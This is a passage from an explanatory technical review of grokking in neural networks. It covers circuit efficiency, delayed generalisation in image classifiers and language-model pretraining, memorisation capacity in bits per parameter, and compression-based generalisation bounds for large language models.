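Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory assumes weight decay, but they suggest that gradient descent might prefer efficient circuits even without it. This suggestion has good theoretical support for cross-entropy loss. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier proofs that gradient descent keeps increasing the margin relative to the parameter norm after certain networks have fitted their training data. These networks therefore become more efficient even while the norm grows.

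The reply covers Vedantam and colleagues' linear classifier, and probably also the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained with a modified softmax. It also fits an experiment by Lyu and colleagues, in which a network trained without weight decay learned addition modulo 97 perfectly, but with no sharp jump. We would expect a slow change, because the gradient weakens exponentially as the margin grows.

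Squared error creates no similar pressure to increase the margin, because once the outputs match their targets, making them larger increases the loss. In the ridge regression example, training without weight decay would leave $w_\perp$ at its random starting values forever. Gradient descent there converges to the solution nearest to the starting point rather than the one with the smallest norm. Kumar and colleagues' network generalised under squared error while its norm rose, which the reply doesn't explain. Prieto and colleagues found that deeper networks did not generalise in such settings without regularisation, so this exception may be limited to shallow networks.

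Gning and Dohmatob's model is outside the efficiency theory for another reason. The theory compares two circuits that can each fit the training data, and the noise features in their model can't. Training favours the useful feature because it fits better, even though it needs a larger weight norm.

The experiments that change the output scale or the architecture don't contradict the theory, which requires the generalising circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one but doesn't explain why. Kumar and colleagues offer a reason, and Yildirim's networks show that a suitable design can remove the difference in speed.

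One could test the reply directly by training a network without weight decay and measuring how large its logits are for a given norm as it generalises. With squared error, the targets fix the size of the outputs, so a rising norm alone is strong evidence against the reply.

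## Does the explanation hold for large models and natural data?

The efficiency theory predicts a sharp change only if there are no circuits between the memorising and generalising ones. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* points out that realistic tasks probably don't meet this condition. A language model has to handle spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, so it probably learns many families of circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Efficiency is also harder to define here, because no single circuit fits all the training data.

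Large models could therefore favour compact solutions without ever grokking, and delayed generalisation on natural data would not by itself show that the later solution is more compact.

### Image classifiers

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced delayed generalisation on three kinds of natural data by using very small training sets and multiplying the starting weights by a constant.

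| Task | Training examples | Starting weights, relative to standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 (of 60,000) | 9 times | Test accuracy rises long after the network fits its training data |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 1,000 | 6 times | Overfitting within 100 steps, gradual improvement from about step 1,000 |
| A physical property of molecules | 200 | 3 times | Test loss drops at about step 10,000 |

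With standard starting weights, none of these networks grokked. On the digits, a larger training set reduced or removed the delay even when the starting weights were too large.

Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to the size of the weights. A network generalises well only if its parameter norm is within a certain range, so one that starts far above that range generalises only after its weights shrink. Their estimate of the delay has the same form as Lyu and colleagues' formula, $\ln\alpha/\lambda$. So these experiments show how to create a delay on natural data, but they don't test whether the generalising solution is more efficient.

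The delays were also less dramatic than on modular arithmetic. Liu and colleagues point out that a digit classifier with poor features still gets about 95% of test images right, while a network with poor features for addition can only guess. We would expect this difference if natural tasks have intermediate solutions.

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) found that image classifiers with standard starting weights improved late in training on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. In a ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR10, accuracy on these images began to rise after about 10,000 steps, when ordinary test accuracy had already levelled off. By 200,000 steps the two were almost equal. To delay the rise in ordinary test accuracy on handwritten digits, they had to multiply the starting weights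 by eight.

Even the late robustness depended on leaving out batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets that rescales the signals between layers. When Humayun and colleagues added it, the late improvement disappeared or came much later.

Humayun and colleagues also found that the networks' functions became simpler, in one sense, late in training. They counted how many neurons switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of each image, which measures how irregular the network's function is there. This number rose until the network had fitted its training data, and later fell as the irregularities moved towards the boundaries between classes. But they trained most of these networks without weight decay, and when they varied it, weight decay sometimes sped up the simplification and sometimes slowed it down. It therefore isn't clear that weight decay and circuit efficiency explain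 the simplification.

### Language-model pretraining

Language models usually train on most of their data only once, so they don't spend thousands of epochs on examples they have already memorised. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in an ordinary run of this kind, which was not designed to produce it. They used ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.

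Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions about mathematics, code, common sense and science. Scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many texts, and it had to memorise more for mathematics and code than for the other subjects. Li and colleagues then matched groups of training texts with groups of similar questions. In each pair, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the texts had levelled off, which they call "local grokking".

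This is weaker evidence than a grokking curve for modular addition. The study compares the loss on one task with accuracy on another, and the second task may be harder. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can settle on texts the model has not yet trained on, which isn't memorisation in the usual sense. They also grouped the questions by the step after which the model consistently answered them correctly, so a jump in accuracy near that step is partly a result of the grouping.

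Their measurements of the model's internal routes are more relevant to compactness. While the model was memorising, different texts took increasingly different routes through the experts. After the loss levelled off, the routes became more similar again, except in the last layer, so the model seems to have handled more texts with shared components. The difference between routes had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with benchmark accuracy, but there were at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

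### How much can a language model memorise?

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random text. Each training sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text that a model reads), drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. Nothing in such data allows a model to predict new sequences, so a model that assigns a high probability to a training sequence must have stored information about that sequence. The number of bits stored is 704 minus the number needed to encode the sequence using the model.

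As the dataset grew, the total number of bits stored levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used to store data.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on datasets of real text of different sizes. The loss on new text rose as the dataset size approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room to store each text separately has to share information between texts, which makes it generalise.

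They say "grokking" begins at this point, but they compare models trained on different amounts of data rather than following one model over time. This threshold resembles the critical dataset size in that more data favours generalising. But memorising becomes less efficient than generalising at the critical size, whereas it becomes impossible to memorise everything once the data exceeds the model's capacity.

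In the running example, these two points are far apart. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could store about 816,000 bits. Its 3,830 training answers take up about 26,100 bits, and the whole addition table about 87,000. The network therefore has room to memorise the whole table, but it generalises anyway. The answers for the estimated critical dataset size, between 800 and 2,000 pairs, would take up less than 2% of its capacity. A preference for compact solutions can be observed only while the network has room to memorise, so grokking is better evidence for such a preference than the results on real text.

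The measured capacity depends on the task and the training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that models store about 2 bits per parameter when they learn invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found about the same capacity for a small set of extra weights added to a fixed language model, but treats this as a lower limit because training was short.

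Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers. At that capacity, the network in the running example could still store the whole addition table. They then tested whether capacity determines when a network groks by training transformers on half of the modular division table. Many generalised straight away, although they had more than enough capacity to memorise their training data.

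Speed was a better predictor. Song and Ye measured how long each network took to memorise an equal number of random answers, and how long it took to generalise on division. Grokking began at roughly the network size where memorising became the faster of the two. The time to memorise depended mainly on the share $f$ of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f} \text{ epochs}$$

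This gives about 37 epochs if the data fill a tenth of the network's capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. Larger networks therefore memorise faster and are more likely to grok. Song and Ye used results for moduli up to 139 to predict that no network size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. At moduli 197 and 199, every size they tested had at least one of its ten runs without a delay.

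This explains when a delay occurs, but not why networks end up with the general solution. Song and Ye also found that, for several moduli, the smallest networks to reach near-perfect accuracy had slightly too little estimated capacity to memorise their training answers, so they probably learned something more compact.

### Guarantees for language models

The description-length bound was vacuous for every network that DeMoss and colleagues compressed, but it can be informative for language models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first such results. They treated each document as one training example and restricted training so that the model would be easy to describe:

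1. A random seed fixes the starting weights, so nobody has to store them.
2. Training changes the weights only through a short list of numbers, which a fixed random rule expands into changes to the large weight matrices.
3. Rounding and compressing this list gives the description of the model.

To cap the loss, Lotfi and colleagues mixed the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing.

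For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the bound guarantees that the model's top-ranked next token is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. It also guarantees that the correct token is missing from the 100 top-ranked tokens at most 58.34% of the time, and that the average loss is at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

These guarantees apply to a poor model, which often produced ungrammatical text. Its actual loss on new text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture with ordinary training. The bound for the ordinarily trained model was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. But the bounds did depend on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the words in each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the one for the first choice became vacuous.

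A language model has far more parameters than training documents, so a bound that counts documents requires extreme compression. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead, which gives many more examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved this approach and applied it to ordinary language models, the Pythia family. They chose checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. If a model has $N$ parameters, each rounded to $b$ bits, and trains on $D$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the bound is

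$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{rounding loss}, \qquad C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and $\sqrt{2C}$ is the amount added to the bound by limiting the loss. With 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, $C$ is about 0.1, and Finzi and colleagues put the total gap at about 1.8. Adding this to a typical training loss of 2 gives an upper bound of about 3.8 on the model's loss, while guessing uniformly has a loss of about 11. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is therefore at least 2%, compared with 0.002% for guessing.

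The addition network fails this kind of test because it has too many parameters for its data.

| Model | Parameters per example | Bits per parameter | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition network, 3,830 pairs | 59 | 4 | 237 |
| Language model, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |

The description-length bound becomes vacuous for the addition network when the network's description exceeds about 2.9 bits per example. With weights rounded to 4 bits, the description is still about 80 times too long. A language model at the same precision has a far longer total description, but it is comfortably short enough for the bound to be non-vacuous.

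The token-level guarantee is also weaker in one respect, because it only covers how well the model would predict if each next token were drawn again after the same contexts as in the training data. Finzi and colleagues note that it doesn't directly cover new documents or the quality of the text the model writes.

The same figures suggest why grokking would be hard to produce in ordinary pretraining. A training loss of 2 means about 2.9 bits of each token remain unpredictable. To memorise all these bits, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have to store about 58 bits per parameter, or 16 times the capacity Morris and colleagues measured. Such a model can't first memorise all its training data and then replace memorisation with a better solution. It could still do so for a small, frequently repeated part of the data.

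### Shorter descriptions of larger models

Rounding gives a longer description for every parameter added, whether or not the parameter stores anything useful. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe the model's training instead:

1. A student model generates a numbered list of possible training batches from a known random seed.
2. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one of them. The selection rule ensures that the chosen batches look like the teacher's own text.
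3. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only its number.

Anyone with the seed and the list of numbers can repeat the training and recover the same student. If the student and teacher nearly agree, almost any batch will do, so the number identifying it takes very few bits. Searching for the batches would usually take far too long, but Qiu and colleagues can calculate the length of the code without searching for them.

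For language models with 20 tokens per parameter, the code needs about 1 bit per parameter, and less as models grow. It gives tighter bounds than 4-bit rounding would, even if rounding didn't make the model worse. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss, over a hundredfold increase in the number of parameters. This is the best evidence from language models that training finds solutions that are compact in bits. It doesn't involve delayed generalisation, and it doesn't show that a small parameter norm is the reason. Part of the saving comes from the extra computation a larger model uses to decode its own training data.

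The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same limitation in earlier compression bounds. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) addresses it by including in the bound the loss caused by simplifying the model. The bound's complexity term depends on how many concepts from a fixed pool the simplified model uses.

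Another extension covers training in which a model learns from its own automatically checked answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the usual proofs fail there because the training data depend on the model. It combines a new bound with a method that trains very few parameters.

Repeated data bring language models closer to the conditions for grokking. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the complexity term grew faster, so the bound was best after about one pass. The bound correctly predicts gradual overfitting. But every training step lengthens the code, even if the model later forgets what it learned. The code for a network that groks would therefore be longer after generalisation than before, and would not reflect the late fall in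 complexity that DeMoss and colleagues measured. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a code could drop the information that a model has forgotten.
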